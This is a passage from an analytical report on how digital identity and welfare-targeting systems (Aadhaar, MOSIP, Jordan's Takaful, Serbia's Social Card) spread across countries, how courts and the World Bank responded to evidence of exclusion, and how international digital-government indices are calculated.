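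### India as a promoter

India also promotes its model directly. It has agreed to share its digital systems with at least ten governments, including Colombia, Armenia, Kenya, Tanzania and Sierra Leone. It used its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to present these systems as "digital public infrastructure". Trikanad argues that this name, which replaced "India Stack", helped make a contested biometric programme sound like neutral technical infrastructure. She says the court cases and lost benefits are hardly mentioned at international meetings.

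India shares its identity system partly to gain influence. *From physical infrastructure to digital rails* (Singal, 2026) treats Sri Lanka's identity project as an example of how India builds its standing in the region. Other governments now export identity expertise too, and *Public sector joins digital identity export market as countries package DPI capacity* (Macdonald, 2026) names Ethiopia and Pakistan alongside India. Ethiopia adopted MOSIP only a few years ago, so some countries may now learn about the Indian design from a recent adopter.

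Tariq Malik, a former head of Pakistan's identity authority, wants countries that export digital identity systems to share their mistakes as well as their expertise, and to judge systems by redress and local control instead of scale at launch (Macdonald (2026), in *Tariq Malik says countries should export DPI mistakes, not just expertise*). Exporters have little reason to do this while they compete for the same customers.

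### Growth after the warnings

MOSIP had issued 100 million identities by November 2023. At the end of 2025, MOSIP (2025) counted more than 161 million registered people and 29 partner countries, of which 14 had national rollouts, seven had completed pilots and eight were still running pilots. By May 2026 the number of identities had passed 185 million, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. The numbers of partners and national rollouts had not changed, so the growth in those months came from existing partner countries. Nigeria, which is moving the records of more than 124 million people onto MOSIP, could push the total much higher.

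Hariharan named 11 countries that were rolling out MOSIP, preparing to do so or running pilots in late 2023. All 11 were on MOSIP's list two years later, so none had visibly left. Sierra Leone and Guinea had finished their pilots but had not moved to a national rollout. The platform's own staff keep the list, and they may be slow to remove a project that has gone quiet, as Querétaro's test version of X-Road did.

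The Philippines is the largest adopter so far, with more than 90% of residents registered. The system has completed more than 39 million identity checks, according to MOSIP's slides (MOSIP), which is fewer than one per registered person. People can use the identity for health insurance, travel forms and local government services, but these totals suggest that many have rarely needed it. Low use also limits the harm that failed checks could have done.

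#### Ethiopia

Ethiopia built its system with its own staff and support from MOSIP. The system has registered over 45 million people (MOSIP's *News & Events*). By the end of 2025 it had connected 91 agencies, and banks were widely using it to identify customers. Ethiopian developers have also contributed improvements to the shared code.

Ethiopia has tied its digital identity to bank accounts much as India did with Aadhaar, which can exclude people who lack the identity. Ethiopia's central bank has told banks to require the identity from new customers, so people who want an account can no longer easily do without it. MOSIP advises that people should be free to choose, but nothing in its design prevents such a requirement, and the advice has no effect once another regulator makes the number a condition.

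#### Uganda

Uganda was the first country to replace an existing identity system with MOSIP, and moved 20 million residents' records across. Before the move, it already required its national identity card for public health care and an old-age grant, although millions of adults did not have one. Moving existing records to new software does not help people who were never registered. To include them, Uganda would have to make a policy decision to enrol them or accept other documents.

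Hariharan writes that MOSIP's builders drew on lessons from Aadhaar, but the changes he describes do not include a rule on what must happen when a genuine person fails the check. Neither the Ethiopian nor the Ugandan rollout shows a change that can be traced to India's record of exclusion. MOSIP's review of 2025 gives the number of registrations, partners, software releases and people trained, but not the number of people turned away after a failed check, so a government could not use it to learn which adopters had excluded the most people.

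### Jamaica's judges and the Indian dissent

Bad news from India reached Jamaica quickly, through a court case. In 2017, Jamaica's parliament passed a law that set up a national identity database and made it a crime to refuse to enrol without a reasonable excuse. Julian Robinson, an opposition politician, supported a national identity system but challenged parts of the law before it came into force. The hearing opened on 22 October 2018, less than four weeks after the Indian ruling.

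In April 2019 three judges of the Supreme Court of Jamaica struck down the country's whole national identity law in *Julian J Robinson v The Attorney General of Jamaica* (2019). Justice David Batts first explained that the Indian majority had upheld Aadhaar because it collected limited data, restricted sharing and was compulsory only for welfare. He then agreed with Chandrachud's dissent and listed its points, including the finding that Aadhaar had shut out eligible beneficiaries, which brought evidence of harm in India into the Jamaican judgment.

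Chief Justice Bryan Sykes also preferred the Aadhaar dissent, especially on the danger of linking separate databases through one number. Gautam Bhatia, an Indian lawyer who had worked for Aadhaar's challengers, quotes Sykes at length in *The Afterlife of the Aadhaar Dissent*. Bhatia had an obvious interest in the outcome, but Batts's own words are just as clear.

The dissent's effect on the result is harder to judge. The Jamaican law was harsher than India's. It threatened criminal penalties, gave outside parties more access and allowed officials to record blood type and, in some cases, toe prints. Batts also noted that he would have reached the same conclusion under the Indian court's version of the legal test as under the Canadian one he used. Whether Jamaica copied Aadhaar is also uncertain. The two laws had similar structures, but successive Jamaican governments had discussed a national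 identity system for about 40 years.

Jamaica's parliament passed a replacement law in 2021 that made enrolment voluntary. It took a court order, but Jamaica changed its design after a warning from abroad, which Ethiopia and Uganda did not visibly do. A commentary in the Indian outlet ThePrint concluded that the Jamaican ruling had ended hopes of exporting Aadhaar for the time being. MOSIP's later growth shows that the ruling did not discourage other governments for long.

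### Kenya's judges and the Indian majority

The Kenyan case shows that a foreign judgment can help both sides in a lawsuit. In 2018 Kenya's parliament created a single population register and a number for each resident, the Huduma Namba. The Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority that has long struggled to get identity papers, went to court with two human rights commissions. An interim order in April 2019 allowed registration to begin but barred the government from making the number compulsory for welfare or public services. India's Supreme Court had allowed such compulsory use, as a legal commentary points out (Mondaq's *Kenya's Huduma Namba Ambition Fraught With Risk*).

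The Forum called Venkatanarayanan, who had also given evidence against Aadhaar in India. He testified that the Kenyan system was similar to Aadhaar in function and architecture and would end the same way. The petitioners and their supporters also repeatedly cited the Jamaican ruling. The government's lawyers cited a different part of the Indian case, the majority's view that people can't reasonably expect privacy for their fingerprints. The information ministry said it had studied errors made elsewhere, including in India, and had built the system accordingly. The Forum replied that Kenya had left out protections that India had since added to Aadhaar.

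In January 2020 the judges adopted the Indian majority's passage on fingerprints and ruled that collecting biometric data was necessary. They declined to decide whether the system was well designed, saying this was outside their powers and abilities, so they left Venkatanarayanan's main warning unanswered. They accepted that some people risked exclusion, but did not consider this enough to make the system unconstitutional.

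Kenya's court stopped the rollout until the country had a comprehensive legal framework, and it struck down the collection of DNA and location coordinates. It cited India's Aadhaar regulations as an example of the kind of rules Kenya lacked. The court thus used India partly as a model, whereas Jamaica's court had used it mainly as a warning.

In *Kenyan Court Ruling on Huduma Namba Identity System*, Privacy International welcomed the order because India's court had only urged its government to pass a data protection law. The organisation was not neutral, since its researcher Tom Fisher had testified for the petitioners. His evidence on exclusion and data breaches, drawn from identity systems around the world, persuaded the judges that the risks were real.

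Kenya's government soon announced that it was starting to issue numbers, and it launched the cards in November 2020. In October 2021 the High Court found the rollout illegal because the government had not first assessed its effect on data protection, according to Digital Watch's *Kenya*. A later government started again with a new number, the Maisha Namba.

Jamaica and Kenya share English and the common law with India, so their lawyers could read the Indian judgment and cite it directly. That would be harder for lawyers in Niger, Togo or Burkina Faso, which also adopted MOSIP but are French-speaking and have a different legal tradition. Courts can also act only if someone sues. Trikanad expects the risks of systems like Aadhaar to be greatest where judges are weakest.

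## Poverty scoring in Jordan and Serbia and the role of the World Bank

The World Bank lends governments money for development and, unlike MOSIP's team, can make its support depend on a new law or database. It is the world's largest lender for social protection, according to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), a critical report on cash benefits in Jordan. The Bank has used such loans to promote software that helps governments decide which poor families to pay.

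Jordan and Serbia both built systems of this kind with the Bank's help. Jordan's software estimates how poor each family is and ranks it against the others, while Serbia's compares official records with fixed limits on income and property.

### How a proxy means test works

A benefits office can often look up the wages of someone with a formal job, but not the earnings of a street vendor or a farm labourer. Many governments therefore use a proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from observable traits such as its size, housing and possessions.

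To build the formula, statisticians survey a few thousand households and record both their traits and their spending. They then fit an equation such as

$$\log y_i = a + b_1x_{i1} + b_2x_{i2} + \dots + e_i$$

where $y_i$ is spending per person in household $i$, the $x$ terms are its traits and the $b$ terms are the weights that fit the survey best. The last term, $e_i$, is the part of spending that the traits do not explain. The benefits agency collects the same traits from applicants, whose true spending it does not know, and uses the weights to estimate it.

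In a simplified, invented version of the formula, a family's estimated monthly spending per person starts at 90 dinars. The formula adds 20 if the head of the household finished secondary school and 30 if the family owns a car, and subtracts 6 for each child. A family with two children, a car and a head who finished school gets an estimate of 128 dinars. A family with four children, no car and a head who did not finish school gets 66. If the first family's only earner loses his job, its actual spending may halve within weeks, but the estimate stays at 128 as long as the family keeps the car.

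The cut-off depends on the budget, because the agency pays the family with the lowest estimate first and works upwards until the money runs out. In the next invented example, 1,000 families apply, and 200 of them are truly poor.

| Invented data | Money for 200 families | Money for 100 families |
|---|---|---|
| Poor families paid | 120 | 70 |
| Poor families left out | 80 | 130 |
| Other families paid | 80 | 30 |
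| Exclusion error (share of the poor left out) | 40% | 65% |
| Inclusion error (share of payments going to families who are not poor) | 40% | 30% |

Halving the budget raises the exclusion error from 40% to 65% with the same formula. With money for only 100 families, even a perfect formula would leave out half of the poor families, so the formula's mistakes account for the other 15 percentage points. The share of poor people a programme misses is therefore weak evidence about its formula unless the budget is also known.

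In an experiment in 640 Indonesian villages, published in 2012, Vivi Alatas, Abhijit Banerjee and other economists found that a proxy means test misclassified about 30% of households. When villagers ranked their neighbours instead, they misclassified slightly more, about 33%, but people were happier with the result.

Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle tested several such formulas on survey data from nine African countries. The standard method screened out many people who were not poor, but it also missed many who were. Even with enough money to end poverty if every poor person could be identified, no method cut the poverty rate by more than about a quarter. The World Bank published these results as a working paper in 2016, three years before Jordan launched its programme.

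### From Latin America to the Middle East

Chile began scoring poor households by their housing and family circumstances around 1980, and other Latin American governments adopted similar methods in the 1990s. Mexico's Progresa programme, launched in 1997, paid mothers in poor villages if their children attended school and health check-ups. Governments elsewhere then copied the idea of regular cash transfers to families selected as poor.

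The World Bank has long promoted transfers of this kind, and more recently it has paid for social registries, databases of households that several aid programmes can use. According to Human Rights Watch, the number of countries with a social registry rose from 23 in 2013 to 60 in 2022. Eight of the Bank's ten borrowers in the Middle East and North Africa have taken loans to build or upgrade registries and related systems. Morocco's loan dates from 2017, Tunisia's from 2019, Lebanon's from 2021, and Iraq's and Egypt's from late 2022.

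The Bank's argument for targeting is that governments with little money can reach more of the poor this way than by paying everyone. Its 2022 study of targeting called the proxy means test a "Rorschach test" because people see such different things in it. Finance ministries often find it modern and scientific and like the protection it gives against politicians who hand out benefits as favours, while some communities find it mysterious.

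### Jordan's Takaful

Jordan had chosen aid recipients by estimated poverty since 2004, but in its 2019 strategy the government admitted that the earlier programmes had reached only a minority of poor Jordanians, and blamed tight budgets and poor methods. In May 2019 it launched Takaful (Arabic for "solidarity") with the help of two World Bank loans totalling $2 billion. The loans supported economic reforms under International Monetary Fund programmes, including ending fuel subsidies and raising the sales tax. Of this money, $200 million was for improving social assistance to soften the effect of higher prices.

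The National Aid Fund, which runs Takaful, first uses records from 37 government bodies to check basic conditions, such as whether the applicant is a Jordanian citizen and whether the household falls below the official poverty line. It then ranks the remaining families with a 57-indicator formula modelled on the proxy means test, and pays the poorest first. Payments range from 40 to 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month.

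The Fund has not published the indicators or their weights, which it says change constantly, but it described several of them to Human Rights Watch:

- A family does better in the ranking if a woman heads it, if a member is chronically ill, if it has many children or if it lives in a region with few jobs.
- Using more water and electricity counts against a family. So does an older car, and the formula credits each farm animal with a set income.
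- A car less than five years old, or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars, rules a family out altogether.
- If the income a family reports is higher than the formula's estimate, the Fund uses the reported income.

The last rule lets an applicant's own statement make the family look richer but never poorer.

Human Rights Watch interviewed 70 people between October 2021 and April 2023. Forty-five had applied for help, at least 36 of them to Takaful. Human Rights Watch also read 395 posts and comments in two Facebook groups, reviewed loan documents, and wrote to the Fund and the Bank. This kind of research can show how the formula goes wrong but not how often, and Human Rights Watch warns that the Facebook material is not representative.

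The clearest problem is that the formula counts only the Jordanian members of a household, and Jordanian women generally cannot pass their citizenship to their husbands or children. A woman with a Syrian husband and three children therefore counts as a household of one, which makes her less likely to qualify and limits her to 40 dinars if she does. The Fund confirmed this, so the finding does not depend on the interviews.

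Electricity use is also a doubtful sign of wealth. In a 2020 study of housing in Amman, almost 75% of the low- to middle-income households surveyed lived in badly insulated flats, which cost more to heat. Most of the applicants who discussed their electricity with Human Rights Watch used 500 to 600 kilowatt-hours a month, well above the median of 300.

The evidence about cars is weaker. Five people thought they were not receiving the benefit because they owned a car, which they needed for work or to carry water, but they were guessing, because nobody had explained the decision to them. The Fund replied that about 25% of recipients own cars. Still, a community activist in one southern village had six or seven of his neighbours' cars registered in his name, so people there clearly believed ownership mattered.

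Many applicants also entered false figures to get through the online form. The Fund had found that people were claiming no income but high expenses, so by its own account it capped declared expenses at about 20% above income. The cap prevented some applicants who lived partly on loans or help from relatives from reporting their real budgets. Ten applicants told Human Rights Watch that they had overstated their income or understated their expenses.

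The World Bank answered that Takaful was among the most redistributive and cost-effective programmes against poverty in Jordan. During the pandemic it helped the government make three months of payments to 237,000 households that relied on informal work. The Bank also said that 99.7% of its $1.014 billion emergency project went directly to recipients as cash. These replies show that the programme delivered money quickly and at low cost, but not how many families the formula misjudged.

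Budget limits in Jordan probably kept more poor families out than the formula did. In the first half of 2022 more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so even a perfect formula would have turned away over 280,000. The UN's International Labour Organization found that all of the country's social assistance reached less than a third of the people officially classed as poor.

Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to replace Takaful with benefits for whole groups, such as all children or all old people. The consultancy Development Pathways put the first-year cost of a modest package at 280 million dinars, less than 1% of national income. Takaful would cost at most 196 million dinars a year for 120,000 families, even if all of them received the highest rate, so the alternative would need at least 84 million more. The dispute is partly about whether Jordan can raise that money. The International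 Labour Organization thinks governments can often raise more money for benefits, while the Bank designs programmes for budgets it treats as fixed.

Until 2021, a family's rank in Takaful also determined how much it received, but the Fund dropped this after people complained that it was arbitrary and confusing. When Human Rights Watch published its findings in June 2023, the Bank was helping the Fund refine the formula and expected to release an evaluation the next month. Human Rights Watch asked for the evaluation to include the formula's weights and exclusion errors.

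### Serbia's Social Card registry

Serbia's parliament passed the Social Card Law in February 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The law set up a registry that draws on tax, pension, employment, property and vehicle databases for records about people who receive or apply for benefits. This should spare applicants from carrying papers between offices, and according to Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023), it has to some extent.

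The registry updates its data periodically and compares them with the eligibility rules. If it finds a mismatch, such as income above the limit, it notifies a social worker and marks the case red, yellow or green by urgency. The social worker then investigates and decides. If a record is wrong, the person must get it corrected in the database it came from. Anyone who loses the benefit has to wait three months before applying again.

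Amnesty International interviewed 21 people who had lost assistance after the law took effect, and studied five case files. One woman's daughter died in February 2023, and a human rights group paid 20,000 dinars, about €170, into the mother's account towards the funeral. The registry treated the gift as income, and she lost her benefit until she won a second appeal months later. One family lost its benefit over two cars that had been sold for scrap years before but were still in its name, because scrap dealers often avoid tax by not transferring ownership.

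Before the registry, social workers knew that such records were unreliable and could make allowances. Several people told Amnesty that social workers now said they could do nothing because the new system had decided. The ministry responsible replied that social workers have full autonomy and that the registry involves no automation. The second claim is hard to accept, since the software gathers the data and selects cases for review by itself. As for the first, social workers' legal autonomy can easily differ from what happens in practice, but Amnesty's sample of 21 people, selected because they had lost their benefits, cannot show how often social workers overruled a warning.

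The registry also brought some people more help. In the first year, the ministry counted 106,838 cases in which existing recipients learned that they could claim something else. It gave no figure for people flagged as ineligible and then removed. Amnesty found that the registry reacted quickly to extra income but did not automatically restore a benefit when that income stopped.

The number of recipients has fallen every time the ministry has released it, but more slowly in the latest year:

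| Date | Recipients | Fall since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | About 211,000 | |
| August 2023 | 176,000 | 35,000 |
| April 2024 | About 167,000 | 9,000 |
| March 2025 | 152,982 | About 14,000 |
| March 2026 | 150,226 | 2,756 |

The first two falls come from Amnesty and from Sesar's talk *The Social Card Registry in Serbia*, which is based on Amnesty's research. The latest figures come from *Social Card continues to push poor people out* (2026), a statement by A 11 Initiative, a Belgrade group that campaigns against the law. The group says that more than 60,000 people have lost their assistance in four years. That number matches the drop in total recipients, which also reflects new recipients and people who found work, moved or died, so it is not a count of people wrongly removed.

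A steep fall that later levels off would make sense if the registry first worked through a stock of old cases. But spending on benefits of this type had already dropped from 3.1% of national income in 2019 to 2.7% in 2021, before the registry began, so the registry probably does not explain the whole decline. The ministry could separate the causes by publishing the reason for each removal.

### How the loan worked

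The World Bank approved a loan of €82.6 million to Serbia on 29 April 2021, two months after parliament passed the Social Card Law. Amnesty says the loan funded the registry, but World Bank (2021) called it a "budget support operation", meaning that the money went to the government in return for reforms rather than to a particular project. The World Bank's *Loan Agreement* bases the financing on the borrower's actions. The Social Card Law was one of eight such actions, alongside reforms of public procurement and environmental policy, according to the *Notice of Registration of a Request for Inspection* (2024) from the Inspection Panel, the Bank's own complaints body.

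The Bank influenced the design through more than its money. Serbia's ministry told Amnesty that the Bank had helped since 2017 with the original concept, the technical specifications, the drafting of the law and the start of operations. The ministry did not name the people involved, so it is unclear whether the same consultants had worked on registries elsewhere. The Bank also publishes general guidance on social registries, including a 2017 note that describes automating the assessment of need as one of their critical functions. A government with little experience of such systems can therefore get a law, a specification and a manual from the same lender. The Bank compares governments' use of technology in its GovTech index, one of the rankings discussed below.

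The loan's measure of success probably also mattered. The Bank expected the law to raise the share of recipients whose data the registry had verified and updated. Serbia could fully meet that target even if the registry verified people against wrong records.

Before the draft became law, Serbia's equality commissioner gave an opinion on it in October 2019 and its data protection commissioner gave one in December 2020. Amnesty cites both among the public bodies that raised concerns. The data protection office said nobody had explained why the registry needed so much personal information. In its own assessment, the ministry rated the risk to personal data as low or very low, and the Bank received a copy.

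### Coercion, emulation or learning

The Serbian ministry confirmed that the Bank required the law as a condition of the loan, which fits the definition of coercion. But Serbian governments had wanted such a registry since 2017, and the minister at the time praised Denmark's version as the "perfect system". Serbia worked with Danish officials and copied parts of their model. The Bank was probably paying Serbia to do something it already wanted to do, or at least to do it sooner. The loan programme closed at the end of 2022 and Serbia has kept the registry for more than three years since, so Serbia was probably not acting only for the money.

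Serbia's choice of Denmark looks more like emulation than learning. The minister admired a system that could find people in need automatically and spare them long applications. But the Serbian registry covers only people who have already applied or receive benefits, and the ministry told A 11 Initiative that applying is up to each citizen. Serbia thus copied the data checks but not the feature the minister had admired. By 2020, critics had accused Denmark of mass surveillance of benefit recipients, partly because of its fraud detection, but Serbian officials still called Denmark a good example in 2023.

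The World Bank had more leverage in Jordan, because its loans there were far larger and came during an unpopular reform programme. But Jordan had also been selecting poor families for 15 years, and its officials had identified the weaknesses of their earlier methods themselves. A simulation by the Bank's staff, using Jordan's household survey, found that Takaful's ranking came close to families' actual poverty. This was evidence about results, so some learning took place. However, the Bank was financing Takaful, and its staff tested the formula on survey data rather than on applicants' files, which contained faulty records and altered answers.

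### Complaints to the lender

The World Bank did not reply to Amnesty's five requests for comment before its 2023 report. In its own favourable completion report on the Serbian loan, the Bank said that the registry had helped the government find people who were wrongly excluded or included, and that the appeals procedure had reduced the effect of any wrongful exclusions. A 11 Initiative later learned that recipients had filed only 1,818 appeals in four years, equal to about 3% of the fall in the number of recipients. Some of those who did not appeal had no case, but the figure is hard to reconcile with a procedure that protects people well. According to A 11's complaint, recipients had 15 days to gather evidence and got no money while they waited.

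A 11 took the case of six people to the Inspection Panel on 31 March 2024, the last day allowed. The Bank's management answered that the harm had nothing to do with the law or the registry, which it said had made social protection fairer and more inclusive. It had also argued, correctly, that the registry adds no new eligibility rules, but the funeral gift shows that a new way of checking an old rule can change who gets paid.

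In November 2024 the World Bank's Inspection Panel recommended investigating whether the Bank had examined carefully enough, before lending, if the registry might wrongly cut people off or leave them with slow and inaccessible appeals. After informal discussions prompted by members of the Bank's board, management offered a list of actions instead. According to the Inspection Panel's *Public Sector Efficiency and Green Recovery DPL (P164575)*, the panel then put off its decision, received a progress report in December 2025 and withdrew its recommendation. The board agreed on 18 December that there would be no investigation.

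The Inspection Panel's *Board Approves Panel Recommendation Not to Investigate* (2025) records that by then the Bank had held workshops on the lessons of the registry with civil society groups, most of them representing Roma, a minority over-represented among Serbia's benefit recipients. It had also supported training for the officials who oversee social workers and produced research on Serbian social assistance. These steps may improve how people use the registry, but they do not change the law, pay back lost benefits or establish how many removals were wrong. As of June 2026, Serbia's Constitutional Court had not ruled on a challenge that A 11 filed in April 2022.

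### What later borrowers could have known

Egypt and Iraq took their loans in late 2022, before Human Rights Watch and Amnesty published their findings on Jordan and Serbia in 2023, so they cannot have ignored those findings. They could have known about the general weaknesses of proxy means tests, which the Bank's researchers had described six years before the loans. Registries spread despite those weaknesses, but the count of 60 countries ends in 2022 and cannot show whether growth slowed after the two reports.

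Only one of the actions that the Bank reported in the Serbian case applies beyond Serbia. Bank staff who prepare loans of this type must now take training on checking for social and environmental harm. The Bank's list did not include warning other borrowers. The Bank had taken the design from country to country and was also best placed to pass on the complaints, but a government that relied on the 2023 completion report would have read mainly about a success.

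The most useful place to look for a reaction would be among the Bank's other clients in the western Balkans. In late 2023 Republika Srpska, one of the two parts of Bosnia and Herzegovina, was still planning a registry with the Bank's support. Its officials had time to read about the woman Amnesty called Mirjana, who lost her benefit over the funeral money, before they decided what their own software would count as income.

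## International rankings of digital government

The United Nations, the OECD and the World Bank also influence what governments copy, because each publishes an index of digital government. A minister who wants a better score can see what the leading countries have and install something similar. This would be a form of competition or emulation. Whether the indices also spread news of failure depends on whether a government's score falls when its systems harm people.

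### What the three indices measure

| | UN E-Government Development Index | OECD Digital Government Index | World Bank GovTech Maturity Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | 193 UN members and Palestine | 36 OECD members in the latest edition | 197 economies |
| Measures | Online services, telecommunications, education | Strategies, institutions and standards for digital government | Whether certain systems, laws and bodies exist |
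| Main evidence | Volunteers' checks of government websites, statistics from UN agencies | Governments' answers to a survey | Governments' answers, or public websites if they did not reply |
| Latest results | November 2026 | February 2026 | December 2025 |

The UN index is the oldest of the three, with surveys going back to 2001. UN DESA's *E-Government Survey 2024* (2024), from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, gives the formula as the plain average of three scores between 0 and 1:

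$$\text{EGDI} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(\text{OSI} + \text{TII} + \text{HCI})$$

OSI is the score for online services, TII for telecommunications and HCI for human capital, which is mostly schooling and literacy. A government can change its online services much faster than its schools or phone networks. For most online features, a country gets 1 point if the feature exists and 0 if it doesn't. For tasks such as applying for a benefit, it gets 0 if nothing is online, 1 if information is online but the person must finish offline, and 2 if the whole process is online, from application to final document.

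The department then counts the points in five categories and expresses each total as a $z$-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the world average. It weights these and rescales the sum $T$ so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

$$T = 0.45\,z_{\text{services}} + 0.35\,z_{\text{participation}} + 0.10\,z_{\text{institutions}} + 0.05\,z_{\text{content}} + 0.05\,z_{\text{technology}}$$

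$$\text{OSI} = \frac{T - T_{\min}}{T_{\max} - T_{\min}}$$

Suppose a country takes twelve services that had no online presence and puts them fully online, which earns it 24 points. If the standard deviation for services is 25 points, its $z$-score rises by 0.96 and $T$ rises by 0.432. If the gap between the highest and lowest $T$ is 3.6, its OSI rises by 0.12. One of the twelve is a benefit application whose software wrongly refuses one eligible person in five. After a scandal, the government withdraws the online application, leaves information about the benefit online and sends applicants back to an office.

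| Invented data | Before | Twelve services online | Faulty service withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online services | 0.490 | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Telecommunications | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| Human capital | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| Index | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.668 |

In the real 2024 results, Kenya was 109th with 0.6314 and Egypt 95th with 0.6699. If no other country changed, the invented country would climb from just behind Kenya to just ahead of Egypt. The faulty service earns the full 2 points because people can apply and receive their refusals online. Withdrawing it would lower the score by a point and put the country back behind Egypt. The loss is tiny, but a country can avoid it by leaving a harmful system running.

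The checks on the data would not catch the problem either. For the 2024 edition, 261 volunteers, who together spoke 67 languages, examined the websites. Two people assessed each country separately, and reviewers dealt with disagreements. The volunteers acted as ordinary users and judged whether they could easily find each feature. They were to use only government-affiliated sources, so a court ruling might have counted but a newspaper's investigation would not. UN DESA itself lists other limits, including that the index may miss services run by states in federal countries and that assessors do not see how many people use a website.

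Since 2024, a fifth of the human capital score has also come from websites. This part measures "e-government literacy", which the department works out from features of government portals such as a search box, live chat and a privacy policy.

The World Bank's *GovTech Maturity Index 2025* (2025) relies even more on whether things exist. It has 48 indicators in four groups, and most are questions about whether an economy has something, such as a tax portal, a data protection law or a shared platform for exchanging data. Officials in 158 economies answered the questions, and Bank staff checked the answers with the help of AI tools. The index is the average of the four group scores, and it sorts economies into bands from A to D.

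Five of the 48 indicators come from other sources, and three of those five are the components of the UN index. The UN department also compares its results with other international benchmarks before publishing them. A country's high scores on both indices are therefore not independent of each other.

The OECD's Digital Government Index covers member countries and some candidates for membership. *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re‑usable Data Index* describes it as a benchmark of governments' efforts to lay the foundations for digital change. The 2025 edition counts only policies and projects from 2023 and 2024, so a failure that came to light earlier would probably not affect it.

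### What the latest editions report

South Korea came first in the UN survey of digital government published on 19 November 2026, ahead of Denmark and Singapore. The average score rose from 0.6382 to 0.6675 in two years, according to *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The survey put 151 of 194 countries in its top two groups, up from 138, and ten in the lowest.

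South Korea rose from fourth to first overall in the 2026 U.N. E-Government Survey, although it fell from first to fourth for online services. Its ranks for telecommunications and human capital improved, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Leads 2026 U.N. E-Government Survey After 12-Year Gap* (2026), which drew on the Korean interior ministry's announcement. The ministry also said that the infrastructure score now covered systems for digital identity and data exchange. If so, governments without a system like MOSIP or X-Road have a new reason to adopt one, regardless of what courts and economists have found about such systems elsewhere.

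The theme of the 2026 edition was "From Digital Government to Agentic Government", according to UN DESA's *Report on the Implementation of the Outcomes of the World Summit*. The edition warns governments about the risks, and Xinhua reports that it calls for officials to keep responsibility for decisions and for safeguards that auditors can check. But the published results are counts of adoption and access, and none of the reported figures is a rate of wrong decisions.

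The World Bank's 2025 results are similar. The Bank put 80 economies (41%) in band A, up from 35% in 2022. About 59% said they used digital identity for public services, and 45% had guidelines on the ethical use of AI. India, Jordan and Serbia are in band A. Their other systems may well justify that rating, but under the questions asked, the lost rations in Jharkhand and the funeral money in Serbia could not have lowered it.

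The World Bank records some abandonment of systems, which diffusion studies often miss. Since 2022, 9% of economies have discontinued their open government portals, and payroll systems have gone backwards in about 11%. The Bank links the payroll losses mostly to conflict and fragile states. It mentions maintenance problems with portals, but the figures do not show whether any government closed a system because it had done harm. Some recorded declines may also reflect changes in the evidence rather than in government. Of the 11 economies that dropped a band, five had not answered the survey, and the Bank suggests that it may have found too little public information about them.

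The Bank's staff also asked how much people used the systems and how well they performed, but only a few economies could provide strong evidence. *Digital governments at a turning point*, the overview of the OECD's 2026 Digital Government Outlook, reaches a similar conclusion about richer countries. It finds that progress remains concentrated in strategies and frameworks, and that governments have built shared digital systems that are underused. The OECD's *Strengthening digital public infrastructure and data governance* reports that shared systems such as data-sharing platforms and single entry points for online services are now in place across the member countries.

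### Whether governments aim at rank

Some governments have made a high ranking an official goal. Australia aimed to be one of the world's top three digital governments by 2025, then dropped the target in a later strategy. It still came second in the OECD's 2025 index, according to Global Government Forum's *Korea, Australia and Portugal ranked top for digital government*. In the UN survey of 2026 it was in the top ten but behind at least three other countries, so whether it met its old target depends on which ranking is used.

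Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030 plan aimed for a place in the top five, according to neom-paradise's blog post *Saudi Vision 2030 playing key role in kingdom’s rise in digital government* (2026). The post is a weak source, but the kingdom did rise from sixth in the UN ranking in 2024 to fourth in 2026, judging by the order in which Xinhua lists the leaders.

Countries ranked much lower also publicise their positions. The day after the UN released its 2026 results, the state broadcaster Radio Pakistan published *Pakistan climbs 17 places to rank 119th in UN E-Government Development Index* (2026), and Times of Oman published *Oman advances eight places to rank 33rd in UN e-Government Index 2026* (2026). An advocate of Chile's reforms called the country's OECD result "a source of pride", according to Biometric Update's *South Korea, Australia, Portugal top OECD Digital Government Index for 2025*.

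The World Bank states that its GovTech Maturity Index "is not a ranking", but it publishes numerical scores, and governments have used them to rank themselves. Bahrain's digital government authority, iGA, announced in *World Bank Group’s 2025 GovTech Maturity Index (GTMI) ranks Bahrain second regionally* (2025) that the country was 15th in the world. A week earlier, Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 2nd globally in digital government* (2025) had given Saudi Arabia's score as 99.64%.

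These announcements show that governments like good ranks, but not that they changed any policy to get one. A government might build a tax portal because taxpayers wanted it, and rise in the rankings as a result. *Doing Business*, another World Bank product, provides stronger evidence. It ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and a 2019 study by the political scientists Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found that states responded to being ranked and chose reforms strategically to improve their position. The Bank ended *Doing Business* in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for China and several other countries, so the pressure to do well may have affected the figures as well as the reforms.

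The finding may not apply fully to digital government. *Doing Business* influenced investors, which gave finance ministers a reason to care, but few companies are likely to choose a country for its online benefit forms. Comparable research on the digital indices is hard to find. Still, the mechanism would work in much the same way, and governments could probably respond more easily, since they can launch a portal faster than they can reform their commercial courts.

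The UN's *E-Government Development Index (EGDI)* also puts pressure on governments that are content with their existing services. It rates governments relative to one another rather than on an absolute scale. Its questions change as technology does, so a country that leaves its services unchanged can fall in both score and rank.

### The case for ranking

The organizations that publish the indices have good arguments for them. UN DESA says its benchmarks help policymakers judge what counts as good performance and set realistic targets. It says the comparisons in its city index encourage competition and collaboration and lead local governments to adopt best practices. The World Bank presents its index as a reference for designing reforms, and governments that borrow from the Bank probably give it extra weight.

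Rankings also draw attention to countries that have been left behind. About 1.95 billion people live in countries below the average UN score, including some 87% of Africa's population. In the World Bank's index, the gap between the average scores of bands A and D widened from 0.677 to 0.722 between 2022 and 2025. People who must travel for a day to submit a form are also badly served, and an official seeking money for a better system can cite a low rank. Data on whether services exist is also much easier to collect for nearly 200 countries than data on how accurate their decisions are, because most governments do not know how many of their decisions are wrong.

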